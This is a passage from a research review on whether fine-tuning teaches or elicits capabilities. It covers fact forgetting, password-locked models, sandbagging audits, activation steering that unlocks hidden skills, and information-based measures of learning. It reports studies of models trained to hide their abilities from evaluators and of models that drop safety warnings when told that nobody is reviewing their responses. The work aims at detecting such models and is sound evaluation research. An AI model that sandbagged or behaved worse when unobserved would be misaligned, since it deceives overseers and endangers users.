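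When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on biographies of new people, its performance on the people it had already learned collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the training set only partly helped. They attribute the collapse to the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store many facts. The attention layers, which move information between tokens, behaved almost the same as before, and a toy network with no attention collapsed similarly.

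Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found evidence that attention is involved. They fine-tuned pretrained models on biographies, and learning unknown facts weakened the models' attention to the person's name in a question. Adding a few known facts late in training restored the attention and much of the accuracy. The damage was worst when every fact of one type, such as people's universities, was unknown. Even a few unknown facts then did more harm than the same number mixed with known facts of that type.

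These findings may be compatible. Attention depends on the output of earlier layers, so changing the feed-forward layers can alter it even if the attention weights stay the same.

The best evidence that a model can retain facts after its recall of them collapses comes from *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers overlapped with B's but not A's. The model's recall of A collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly declined. Recall recovered even though the fine-tuning data contained nothing about group A, so many of those facts must still have been stored.

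Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to a shift shared by the representations of all the people. Training on the new people moves every representation in the same direction, towards answers that are common in the new data. This hides A's facts without scrambling them. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift interferes with recalling them, so further training reverses it. Meanwhile, smaller changes to individual facts build up and cause lasting loss. When the new answers overlapped with both groups, there was a slow decline instead of a collapse and recovery.

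Interference therefore looks like the main reason models lose facts, while learned guessing affects their answers about facts they never had. A sudden collapse in recall early in fine-tuning may mostly mean that the model has lost access to the facts, while a slow decline looks more like the facts being overwritten. It is less clear which of these explains the 15-point fall in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment. They acknowledge that some of the facts may still be in the model but harder to recall.

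### Adding facts without the damage

The fall is also avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues compared training different parts of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same known and unknown facts.

| Weights trained | Unknown facts learned | Held-out facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Training only the attention layers taught the model the question-answering task but almost none of the new facts. That is a good choice for a developer who wants to elicit existing knowledge and doesn't need to add any.

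Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation to add facts safely. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch, saved a frozen copy, and then continued training on all the facts with a penalty for moving away from the copy's output probabilities. The model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without self-distillation, within 1.5 points, and its accuracy on held-out facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak. Several methods that restrict changes to the weights, including LoRA adapters and weight decay, worked much less well.

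Both remedies also helped when the training data was 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. Standard fine-tuning reduced accuracy on held-out facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 85.2% and attention-only training to 86.0%. A judging model preferred the model's responses 38.8% of the time before tuning, 50.5% after standard fine-tuning and 47.2% after attention-only training. Attention-only training therefore produced nearly three-quarters of standard fine-tuning's improvement in following instructions, without changing the layers that the model needed to store new facts in the earlier experiment.

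### Teaching facts with synthetic text

Kaplan and colleagues' model learned over 90% of its new facts from one question and answer per fact, repeated over many epochs. But they tested it on the same questions it had trained on. Zucchet and colleagues distinguish this kind of memorisation from knowledge that a model can use when the wording changes. Teaching such knowledge seems to take much more varied text.

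In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. They then tested it on four-choice questions without giving it the texts during the test. Training directly on the texts left it slightly worse than the base model. Adding more paraphrases of the texts helped little, and the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens.

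A method called EntiGraph worked better. It has GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each text, then write about how pairs and groups of three are related. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times as many as in the original texts. Training on them raised the model's accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. The base model scored 60.4% when a search system gave it relevant passages with each question, so training provided about 80% of the gain that search did.

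In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model suggest ways to study each document, such as making a timeline or setting itself questions, and write new text based on them. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words from each of several methods and tested it on 3,449 obscure questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia.

| Training text | Correct answers |
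|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.4% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |

The base model scored 65.9% with the documents in its prompt, so after Active Reading it could answer from memory about as well as it could with the documents in front of it. But Active Reading used 4 billion words, over a million for each test question, although the documents also contain many other facts. Some of the gain may also be elicitation, because these Wikipedia articles were almost certainly in the model's pretraining data.

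Adding more Wikipedia articles to the training set substantially reduced the score at first. The score recovered when the researchers made training more like pretraining by using a learning rate 30 times higher and a larger share of ordinary pretraining text. They then generated a trillion tokens from 6 million articles and trained an 8-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on factual questions.

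Fine-tuning can therefore teach facts well, given enough varied text. But to teach the contents of just 265 texts, EntiGraph used about 600 times as many tokens as LIMA's training set contained.

### From facts to skills

The same argument doesn't carry over directly to skills. Arbitrary facts, such as people's birthplaces, have little to do with one another, so a model has to learn each one separately. This also makes them useful for testing methods that measure learning in bits. A thousand worked additions, however, all use the same procedure, so each can reinforce what the model learned from the others.

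In Palit and colleagues' simplified model, a change that all the training examples require has a fixed weight, however many examples there are, while the correction for one particular fact has a weight of $1/n$ in a set of $n$ examples. The model therefore learns what the examples share long before it learns their individual answers. In their experiment, the answers to the new facts all came from one half of the vocabulary. Pretraining had used both halves, so this restriction was new to the model, but the model learned it quickly. A new skill might also be quick to learn if its examples all require the same change.

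How fast a model learns is better evidence of prior knowledge when the examples being compared are otherwise alike. Gekhman and colleagues' known and unknown facts had the same format and came from the same dataset, so the difference in how fast the model fitted them probably reflects what it already knew. No such comparison exists for LIMO or s1, because nobody has a set of equally difficult mathematical skills that the model certainly lacked.

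Artificial grammars allow a closer test, with rules instead of facts. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a network that learned a grammar with several levels of rules and was then fine-tuned on data with some of the rules deleted. For a time, the network suppressed most of the deleted rules but could relearn them much faster than a network starting from random weights. After much longer fine-tuning, it lost this advantage. Throughout, it was slower than a new network to learn the lowest-level rules, because a new network needed very few steps to learn them and the fine-tuned one first had to undo the suppression.

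## Models whose hidden skill is known in advance

Nobody can look up what the starting models for LIMO and s1 could already do, so premise 3 stays open for them. Researchers can get round this by hiding a skill themselves. To make a password-locked model, they train it to do a task well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. If the model succeeds with the password, the skill is certainly there, and they can test whether fine-tuning brings it out without the password. (Donoway and colleagues create known cases differently, by teaching a model the skill beforehand.)

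### How few demonstrations it takes

Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models with about 7 billion parameters on four tasks. The ceiling for each task is the locked model's score when the prompt includes the password.

| Task | Locked model | Model it imitates without the password | Demonstrations | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | DeepSeek-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions | Near the ceiling |
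| MATH problems | DeepSeek-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions | Near the ceiling |
| Explaining the bug in a program | DeepSeek-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference explanations | Fast, but well short of the ceiling |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | Mistral 7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers | Near the ceiling, after a few hundred |

On the three tasks with long answers, training on 512 demonstrations was little better than training on four, and a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required far more demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer gives the model less information and is easier to memorise. One letter out of four carries at most two bits, so a few hundred MMLU answers may well contain less information than one long solution.

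When training on four demonstrations, the researchers made many passes through the set. They tried between 64 and 256 and kept whichever number gave the best test score, which slightly inflates the results.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own ceiling, and adding demonstrations didn't close the gap. They think copying all of the weaker model's mistakes was too hard for the locked models. For the bug explanations, the problem was instead that the locked model had learned its hidden skill from a version of itself improved by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning works better on this task than fine-tuning on the reference explanations. Greenblatt and colleagues also think the model couldn't fit the reference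 explanations well. Demonstrations from the improved version brought the score close to the ceiling.

This is a problem for evaluators, who may not have demonstrations that show the skill at the level they are looking for. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Performance measured this way could be well below what the model can do.

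### From one hidden skill to others

Unlocking one skill often unlocked others. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single domain, such as algebra or the easiest problems, and tested them on the other domains. On MATH, the models did as well as models trained on demonstrations from every domain. Transfer was also strong between programming and mathematics in a model locked on both. On MMLU, transfer depended on the subject. Giving each domain its own password had little effect on transfer.

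In another test, a model solved problems well in English but badly in Spanish with an unfamiliar mathematical notation. Fine-tuning it on a few correct Spanish solutions fixed this, even though it had seen none in that form while the researchers were locking it.

Transfer can also fail completely. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (sandbagging means hiding one's real ability in a test), Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) locked two copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which is ten times the size of Greenblatt and colleagues' models. One copy, Cedar, imitated an 8-billion-parameter Llama on a wide range of tasks. The other, Oak, did so only on hacking challenges. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned the models on one demonstration from a stronger model.

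A single demonstration raised Cedar's score above its password score on every task tested. Training it on one graduate-level science question also raised its hacking score by 17 points. Training Oak on one reasoning question raised its reasoning score by 7 points but didn't change its hacking score. One demonstration of hacking raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points.

Transfer is a poor test of whether a skill was hidden, although METR counts wide transfer, where fixing one task also improves many others, as a sign of a spurious failure. Oak's failure at hacking was entirely spurious, yet fixes for other tasks did not improve its hacking. An 8-billion-parameter Llama in which nobody had hidden a skill gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks from one programming demonstration.

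### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

Hofstätter and colleagues compared several ways of recovering a hidden skill in two kinds of test model. The first was the standard password-locked kind. They designed the second to resist elicitation by training it with circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute), here when the password is missing.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the skill from both kinds of model, but activation steering, which changes a model's activations as it runs, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Hofstätter and colleagues found signs that combining methods helps, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever an evaluator can do it.

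Work from 2026 supports that recommendation on larger models, with exceptions. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the difference between the locked and unlocked scores, and all of it in the largest model.

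They also found a kind of steering that works. Let $h$ be the model's activations at one layer, and let $v$ be the direction, scaled to length 1, in which the average activations differ with and without the password. Le and colleagues replace $h$ with

$$h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t^\star v.$$

This replaces $h$'s component along $v$ with $t^\star$, its average value when the password is present. Doing this at up to five layers recovered 94% to 101% of the difference.

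In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy stayed low until the value along $v$ had moved about 60% of the way from locked to unlocked, and then it jumped. Smaller shifts don't unlock the skill, which may be why earlier attempts at steering failed. This threshold also helps explain why so few demonstrations are enough. Two pairs of activations, with and without the password, located $v$ well enough to recover 97% of the difference. An auditor would still need some activations from the model with the skill unlocked, and may have no way to get them.

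Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues got much worse results from fine-tuning in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (2026). They tested Hofstätter and colleagues' models, which were built from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
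|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the response | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

For the last method, Niyigaba and colleagues looked for attention heads (small units within the attention layers) whose activity became less coordinated with related heads when the model underperformed. They then trained small corrections to those heads alone, using the same number of demonstrations as ordinary fine-tuning. This nearly tripled the score on the password-locked instruct model, so the demonstrations contained enough information to unlock the skill, but ordinary fine-tuning made poor use of it.

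It isn't clear why ordinary fine-tuning did so well for Le and colleagues and so badly here. The two studies used different locked models, and the details of the training may matter a lot. Niyigaba and colleagues also tested models they had simply instructed to underperform. Fine-tuning an adapter raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 from 16.5% to an average of 74.5% on MMLU, but results varied widely between runs. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a set of science questions, full fine-tuning averaged 77%, with a spread of 32 points either way over five runs. Because results vary this much, one failed attempt at fine-tuning is weak evidence that the method doesn't work or that the model lacks the skill.

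### What success and failure show

Most of these experiments start with a skill that is present and measure how quickly fine-tuning recovers it. The inference from few examples runs the other way, from quick success to a skill that was present. Bayes' rule relates the two:

$$\frac{P(\text{present} \mid \text{quick})}{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{quick})} = \frac{P(\text{quick} \mid \text{present})}{P(\text{quick} \mid \text{absent})} \times \frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})}.$$

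Experiments on password-locked models give an estimate of $P(\text{quick} \mid \text{present})$, the chance that a model with the skill shows it after brief fine-tuning. This chance looks high for tasks with long answers. The experiments don't measure $P(\text{quick} \mid \text{absent})$, the chance that a model without the skill would learn it just as fast. If the first probability is close to 1 and models learn one in a hundred absent skills this quickly, quick success multiplies the odds that the skill was present by about 100. If they learn half of absent skills this quickly, it only about doubles the odds.

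Greenblatt and colleagues' weak models give a rough idea of how much training a model needs to learn a skill it lacks. To make Pythia-1B attempt the MATH problems at all, they fine-tuned it on a strong model's solutions to 1,250 problems, a tenth of the dataset. It remained very bad at them, while the locked model needed only a few solutions to recover its skill. But Pythia-1B is much smaller than the locked model, so this doesn't show how fast a 7-billion-parameter model would learn mathematics it lacked.

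In Taylor and colleagues' experiments, one demonstration sometimes improved even models in which nobody had hidden a skill. One such model gained 10 points on hard science questions, and the team trying to identify the sandbagging models continued to suspect it wrongly. At noughts and crosses, a single demonstration raised most models' scores to nearly 100%. The opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win by copying the moves it had been shown. Their success is therefore no evidence that they could already play well.

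Even with Oak, quick improvement was a poor measure of how much skill the researchers had hidden. The password raised Oak's hacking score by 13 points, while the single demonstration raised it by about 35. The other 22 points or so can't have come from undoing the lock. Oak may have had further skill that the password didn't bring out, or it may have learned something from the demonstration, and the scores don't show which.

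Failing to elicit a skill also doesn't prove that the model lacks it. In Niyigaba and colleagues' results, full fine-tuning left the password-locked instruct model at 17.8%, but the same model scored 51.4% with five examples in its prompt. Le and colleagues built their own circuit-broken model, and no method they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the hidden performance, even though the model still scored within 4 points of the original when given the password.

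Reinforcement learning works poorly when a locked model rarely or never produces a correct answer to reinforce. Greenblatt and colleagues had locked models make 640 attempts at a time, trained them on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This worked for programming, where the models sometimes produced a correct answer by imitating Pythia-1B. It worked less well for mathematics, where they hardly ever did, and not at all for models locked to produce random tokens, which never produced a correct answer. Training on demonstrations unlocked even the random-token models, with only slightly more examples than usual.

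### Skills that pretraining left unused

The main objection to this evidence is that a lock is artificial and perhaps weak. Researchers usually add it with a short round of fine-tuning, which a little more fine-tuning might easily undo. A skill that a model learned in pretraining but never used could be much harder to bring out.

Some evidence suggests that the locks break easily. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on answers from the same weak model that the locked models already imitated, which should have taught them nothing. The models' scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks.

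To test whether this explains their main results, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from random weights to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned the full skill first and were locked afterwards, as in the main experiments. Others were trained with the lock from the start. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same score, but a small number was still enough to unlock them.

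This answers the worry about brief training well, though it comes from a toy task and models with 18 million parameters. It doesn't cover skills that pretraining left unused, because a model locked from the start is still trained on the full skill throughout training, whenever the password appears. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that this may make hidden skills more "salient" in their models than in real ones. They expect that ordinary elicitation failures could take many more examples to fix, and say their results are more informative about deliberate sandbagging.

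Le and colleagues found that the direction $v$ that unlocked grade-school science also unlocked hazardous biology, provided they had hidden both skills by fine-tuning. But a direction taken from a model instructed to underperform recovered almost nothing from a model trained to underperform. Different ways of hiding a skill evidently leave different traces inside a model, and a skill that nobody hid on purpose may leave yet another kind.

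It is hard to use password-locked models to test whether fine-tuning can bring out a skill that a model has never used. Researchers know that a locked model already has the skill because it uses the skill when given the password, but it has to practise the skill in training to learn that response. For a skill the model has never used, researchers have no password to confirm that the skill was there before fine-tuning.

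## Counting the bits a model learns

The number of examples is a poor measure of how much information a training set contains. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models needed far more multiple-choice answers than worked solutions, but each answer was a single letter. By comparison, the solutions in s1's training set average 4,700 tokens.

Examples also differ in how much information they give a particular model. If a model already gives the right letter a probability of 99%, training on that letter can hardly change the model. The loss in bits, also called the codelength, measures this information. It is about 0.01 bits at a probability of 99%, 2 bits at 25% and 6.6 bits at 1%, so the same letter carries more information for a model that was confidently wrong than for one that was undecided.

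Adding up the starting model's codelengths over a whole training set would overstate how much the model can learn from the set. If ten solutions all have the same layout, then once the model has trained on one of them, it learns nothing more about layout from the other nine. A fair count requires training the model on each example before measuring the codelength of the next.

### Sending the answers one at a time

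Donoway and colleagues explain such a count with a story about two people. Alice has fine-tuned a language model and wants Bob to have the result. They both have the same starting model, the same training program, including its random seed, and the same training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She could send him the new weights, but that might take billions of bits, so she sends the answers instead.

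Alice encodes the first answer using the starting model's probabilities. Bob decodes it with his copy, and both train their copies on it. The copies are still identical and now predict answers slightly better, so the second answer usually takes fewer bits to send. By the last answer, Bob has rebuilt Alice's model. If Alice went over the training set several times, Bob can do the same without receiving anything more, because he already has all the answers.

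The total length of Alice's messages is

$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i),$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the model's weights after training on the first $i-1$ of them. MDL is short for minimum description length. On a graph of the loss during the first pass through the data, it is the area under the curve.

Before anyone applied this kind of count to fine-tuning, Voita and Titov (2020) used it in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* to study what ELMo, an early language model, had learned about grammar. They left ELMo's weights unchanged and trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's internal activations. For comparison, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the probe to predict that. ELMo couldn't have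 learned the random tags, so the probe had to learn them itself.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

Codelengths were shorter for the grammatical tags than for the random tags at every layer. Accuracy at layer 0 was higher for the random tags, which wrongly suggested that ELMo represented them better. With enough training data, the probe could learn either set, but it needed many more bits to learn the random tags, which ELMo's representations did not help it predict. The experiment is a small-scale version of the difference between eliciting a skill and teaching one, and the researchers knew which task corresponded to each.

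Voita and Titov tried a second way of counting, which explicitly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and got similar results. They conclude that learning from little data and learning with a small network both reflect how strong the pattern in the data is.

One drawback of using total codelength to compare fine-tuning runs is that it includes bits that training can't remove. There are usually several good ways to word an answer, and no amount of training lets a model predict which one comes next. If each answer has 0.2 of these unavoidable bits, a thousand answers add 200 bits to the total, even for a model with nothing left to learn. In 2021, Whitney and colleagues proposed surplus description length, which subtracts, for each example, the lowest average loss that any model of the same type could reach. Donoway and colleagues object that this lowest loss is usually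 unknown and that the method assumes a practically endless supply of data, while fine-tuning sets are often small.

### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues' own measure, excess description length (EDL), subtracts the loss that the trained model actually reaches on new examples:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\,\ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\,\big].$$

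$\theta^*$ denotes the final weights after all training passes, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average loss on held-out examples of the same kind. Each term is the number of extra bits needed to send one answer before the model had finished learning. A developer can calculate EDL from the losses logged during the first pass and one held-out test.

Suppose that two models both start with a loss of 2.0 bits per answer and finish at 0.2. The quick model trains on ten examples. Its loss is 2.0 bits on the first and 0.3 on each of the other nine, so its EDL is

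$$(2.0 - 0.2) + 9 \times (0.3 - 0.2) = 2.7 \text{ bits}.$$

The slow model's loss falls evenly over 1,000 examples and averages 0.9 bits above its final value, so the EDL is about 900 bits. Both models improved by the same amount, but the slow one took in over 300 times as much information from its training data.

The comparison also depends on how many examples each model receives. In the table below, the quick model has a test loss of 0.3 after one example and stays at 0.2 from the tenth example on. The slow model's loss falls at an even rate up to 1,000 examples, so training it on fewer leaves it with a higher loss.

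| Examples | Quick model, EDL | Quick model, EDL per example | Slow model, EDL | Slow model, EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 bits | 1.7 | 0.002 bits | 0.002 |
| 10 | 2.7 bits | 0.27 | 0.1 bits | 0.01 |
| 100 | 2.7 bits | 0.027 | 9 bits | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 bits | 0.003 | 900 bits | 0.9 |

After ten examples, the slow model has the smaller EDL because it has hardly learned anything. A low EDL is therefore a sign of elicitation only if the model has also improved a great deal. The model must also have started with a poor score, since a model that already did the task well before fine-tuning would have a low EDL too.

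The quick model learns only 2.7 bits, but it saves 1.8 bits on every later question, or 1,800 bits over a thousand questions. So few bits can produce such a large saving if fine-tuning only has to select a skill, because the skill is selected once and then helps on every question.

Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL can't be negative on average, provided no training step is expected to worsen predictions on new examples. Training for too long can break this condition. A model that memorises its training set and gets worse on new questions can have a negative EDL, so they recommend stopping training before this happens.

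### What the measure counts

Donoway and colleagues use five toy models to show what EDL does and doesn't measure. Each model is meant to illustrate one effect, not to describe accurately how networks learn.

In the first case, the labels are random. With four equally likely labels, each takes 2 bits to send, so a thousand take 2,000. Training on them doesn't help the model predict new random labels, which also take 2,000 bits per thousand. The EDL is therefore zero, even if the model later memorises the entire training set. EDL counts only information that helps with new examples, so memorised birthplaces would add nothing to it if the test covered other people.

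Some rules apply to only a share $\pi$ of questions. If such a rule saves $\Delta$ bits on each of those questions, learning it lowers the average loss by $\pi\Delta$. A rule that saves 2 bits on 1% of questions lowers the average loss by 0.02 bits, though someone who asks only those questions would notice a large improvement. An evaluator interested in a narrow skill therefore needs a test set devoted to that skill.

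Tasks with many parts produce a more interesting pattern. Suppose that a task has $K$ parts, each example shows one of them at random, and seeing a part once lowers the loss on it by $\Delta$ bits. Donoway and colleagues derive, approximately,

$$\text{EDL} = K\Delta\left[1 - \left(1 + \frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right].$$

With 100 parts and a saving of 2 bits on each, EDL per example is 0.09 bits after 10 examples and 0.53 after 100. It peaks at about 0.60 after 179 examples and falls to 0.20 after 1,000. Early on, each example mostly reveals a part that the model hasn't seen, and the final model can still predict few of the others. Later examples mostly repeat parts it has already learned.

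According to the accompanying proposition, EDL accelerates as the number of examples approaches $K \ln K$, the point at which the model has probably seen nearly every part. For 100 parts, that is about 460 examples, but in the formula the acceleration is over after 100. A researcher looking for the rise with a smallest training set of 200 examples would therefore see only the decline.

The last toy model separates learning a format from learning a skill. A model may have to learn both to write "The answer is" before each answer, which takes very little training, and to find the answer, which takes much more. Learning the format can make EDL per example fall at first, even if the model then has to learn the skill from scratch. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens, or teaching the format before measuring.

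### How much one answer can tell

The remaining toy model is the most directly relevant to small-sample fine-tuning, but Donoway and colleagues contradict themselves about it. A learner starts with $m$ equally likely rules, and one example rules out all but one of them, which removes $\log_2 m$ bits of uncertainty. Donoway and colleagues state in a formal proposition that one example can add no more to EDL than the label's entropy, which is at most $\log_2 k$ bits for $k$ possible labels. But in a later discussion they say that EDL captures the full $\log_2 m$ bits, even for a yes-or-no label.

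Take 1,024 rules and a yes-or-no question to which only one rule gives the answer "yes". Before training, the learner gives "yes" a probability of 1 in 1,024. If the right answer turns out to be "yes", the loss is 10 bits. The learner then knows the rule and makes no more mistakes, so its test loss is zero. By the definition of EDL, this one yes-or-no answer contributed

$$\log_2 1{,}024 - 0 = 10 \text{ bits}.$$

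The cap in the proposition therefore fails for an individual example. The proof assumes that only one rule fits the observed label and that the rules are divided equally among the labels. Both assumptions can hold only when there are as many labels as rules, and then $\log_2 k$ and $\log_2 m$ are equal.

The cap holds on average if the learner's probabilities are accurate. In this example, "yes" is the right answer one time in 1,024, so the expected information from the question is about 0.01 bits. The later discussion also contains the false claim that the mutual information between a label and the rule can be as large as $\log_2 m$ even when the label's entropy is small. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable.

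A single short answer can carry many bits, but only if the model gave it a low probability before training. In Li and Liu's terms, if training raises a response's probability from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2, a factor of 100, the loss on it falls by $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits.

EDL therefore depends on how strongly the model favoured the wrong response before fine-tuning. A model that gave two ways of answering equal probability needs one bit to learn which is correct. A model trained to avoid the correct one, as password-locked models are, might need 20 bits, although both models already had the skill.

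### Falling and rising curves

Donoway and colleagues use this framework to derive ways to tell the two kinds of learning apart. If fine-tuning elicits a skill, EDL per example should fall steadily as the training set grows, because the first few examples supply most of what the model needs. If fine-tuning teaches a skill, EDL per example should rise for a while, as it does for the slow model above and for the task with many parts. Total EDL should also be much larger when fine-tuning teaches a skill than when it elicits one, for the same improvement.

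Donoway tested these predictions in a companion paper, *Bits That Count*, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. *Bits That Count* reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out a large fraction of a model's best performance. The tests covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and complex reasoning.

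Donoway and colleagues preview the same results. The two kinds of curve appeared in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Randomly swapping the labels between examples reduced EDL almost to zero, so EDL wasn't just measuring how much training had taken place.

These curves are only as convincing as the grounds for classifying each task as elicitation or teaching. The preview doesn't explain how the researchers classified tasks for ordinary models. If they classified them by how fast the models learned, the result would be circular.

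One experiment avoids this problem. The researchers took a task that had to be taught and first trained the model on a skill the task requires, such as multiplication in operator notation. When they measured EDL on the original task, its information thresholds were about 10 to 100 times lower than without this training. The curve also changed direction, with EDL per example now falling from the start.

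This is the best evidence that EDL responds to what a model already knows. The task was the same both times, and the researchers had added the skill themselves, so they knew whether the model had it. The experiment also measured how much information a model needs when it lacks the skill, which was not possible with the password-locked models. On this task, quick learning was a good sign that the model had already learned to multiply.

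It is less clear how far the result extends, because multiplication is a compact procedure and the preview gives only a rough range for the reduction, not results for individual tasks. The researchers also taught the relevant skill directly. A model that had learned only a related skill, such as repeated addition, might also need fewer bits, and its curve might look like elicitation even though it couldn't yet multiply.

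### Bits per trained parameter

EDL also suggests that fine-tuning an adapter should work less well than fine-tuning all the model's parameters when a task requires the model to learn more information than the adapter can hold. One way to look for that limit is to divide EDL by the number of trained parameters.

According to Donoway and colleagues, adapters started to fall behind at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter when fine-tuning elicited a skill, and at more than 1 bit per parameter when it taught a new one. For an adapter with a million trainable parameters, that means 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation and over a million for teaching.

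The higher limit is close to what an adapter can store. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that each trained parameter could store between 2.0 and 3.4 bits in a small model, and between 2.0 and 2.5 bits in Qwen2.5. A typical adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters, so at 2 bits each it could hold about 10 megabytes. If each token took one bit, an illustrative rate, that would be about 17 times the space needed for all 1,000 of s1's solutions.

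The same measurements make the lower limit harder to explain. At 0.1 bits per parameter, an adapter is at most a twentieth full, so lack of storage can't be why elicitation fails there. Perhaps a small adapter can't make the change inside the model that would bring out the skill, even if that change takes few bits to specify. Donoway and colleagues leave the reason for both limits open.

How much the trainable weights can store also depends on where they are in the model. With the same number of parameters, adapters on the feed-forward layers stored 1.5 times as much as adapters on the attention layers in the small model, and more than four times as much in a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that models learned almost no new facts when only their attention layers were trained. A limit in bits per parameter for one kind of adapter may therefore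 not apply to another.

A simpler approach is to count trained parameters instead of bits. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training thousands to tens of thousands of randomly chosen parameters recovers 95% of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. The share recovered rose with the number of trained parameters, following a logistic (S-shaped) curve. The paper suggests that this relationship might help distinguish elicitation from teaching.

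The number of parameters needed may not show whether fine-tuning teaches a skill or elicits one, because the limit on bits per parameter may differ between the two. If teaching a skill takes 100 times as many bits as eliciting one, but each parameter can also take in 100 times as many bits during teaching, then both need the same number of parameters. Real tasks are unlikely to balance so exactly, but a count of parameters could easily disagree with a count of bits.

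Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, found a practical use for restricting the number of trained parameters. They used it to look for hidden behaviours, which are things a model can do but does only in unusual circumstances. Donoway co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent support for her earlier work.

Researchers trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the responses. One, for instance, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Five control models never misbehaved in this way. The researchers tried ten ways of provoking the behaviour, such as writing the start of the response themselves, but none distinguished the misbehaving models from the controls.

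Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, but allowed only a random share of the weights to change. With 5% of the weights trainable, each misbehaving model picked up its hidden behaviour more strongly than its control did. With too few trainable weights, neither model learned the behaviour, and with too many, both did. For most behaviours, the difference was clearest when 3% to 10% of the weights were trainable.

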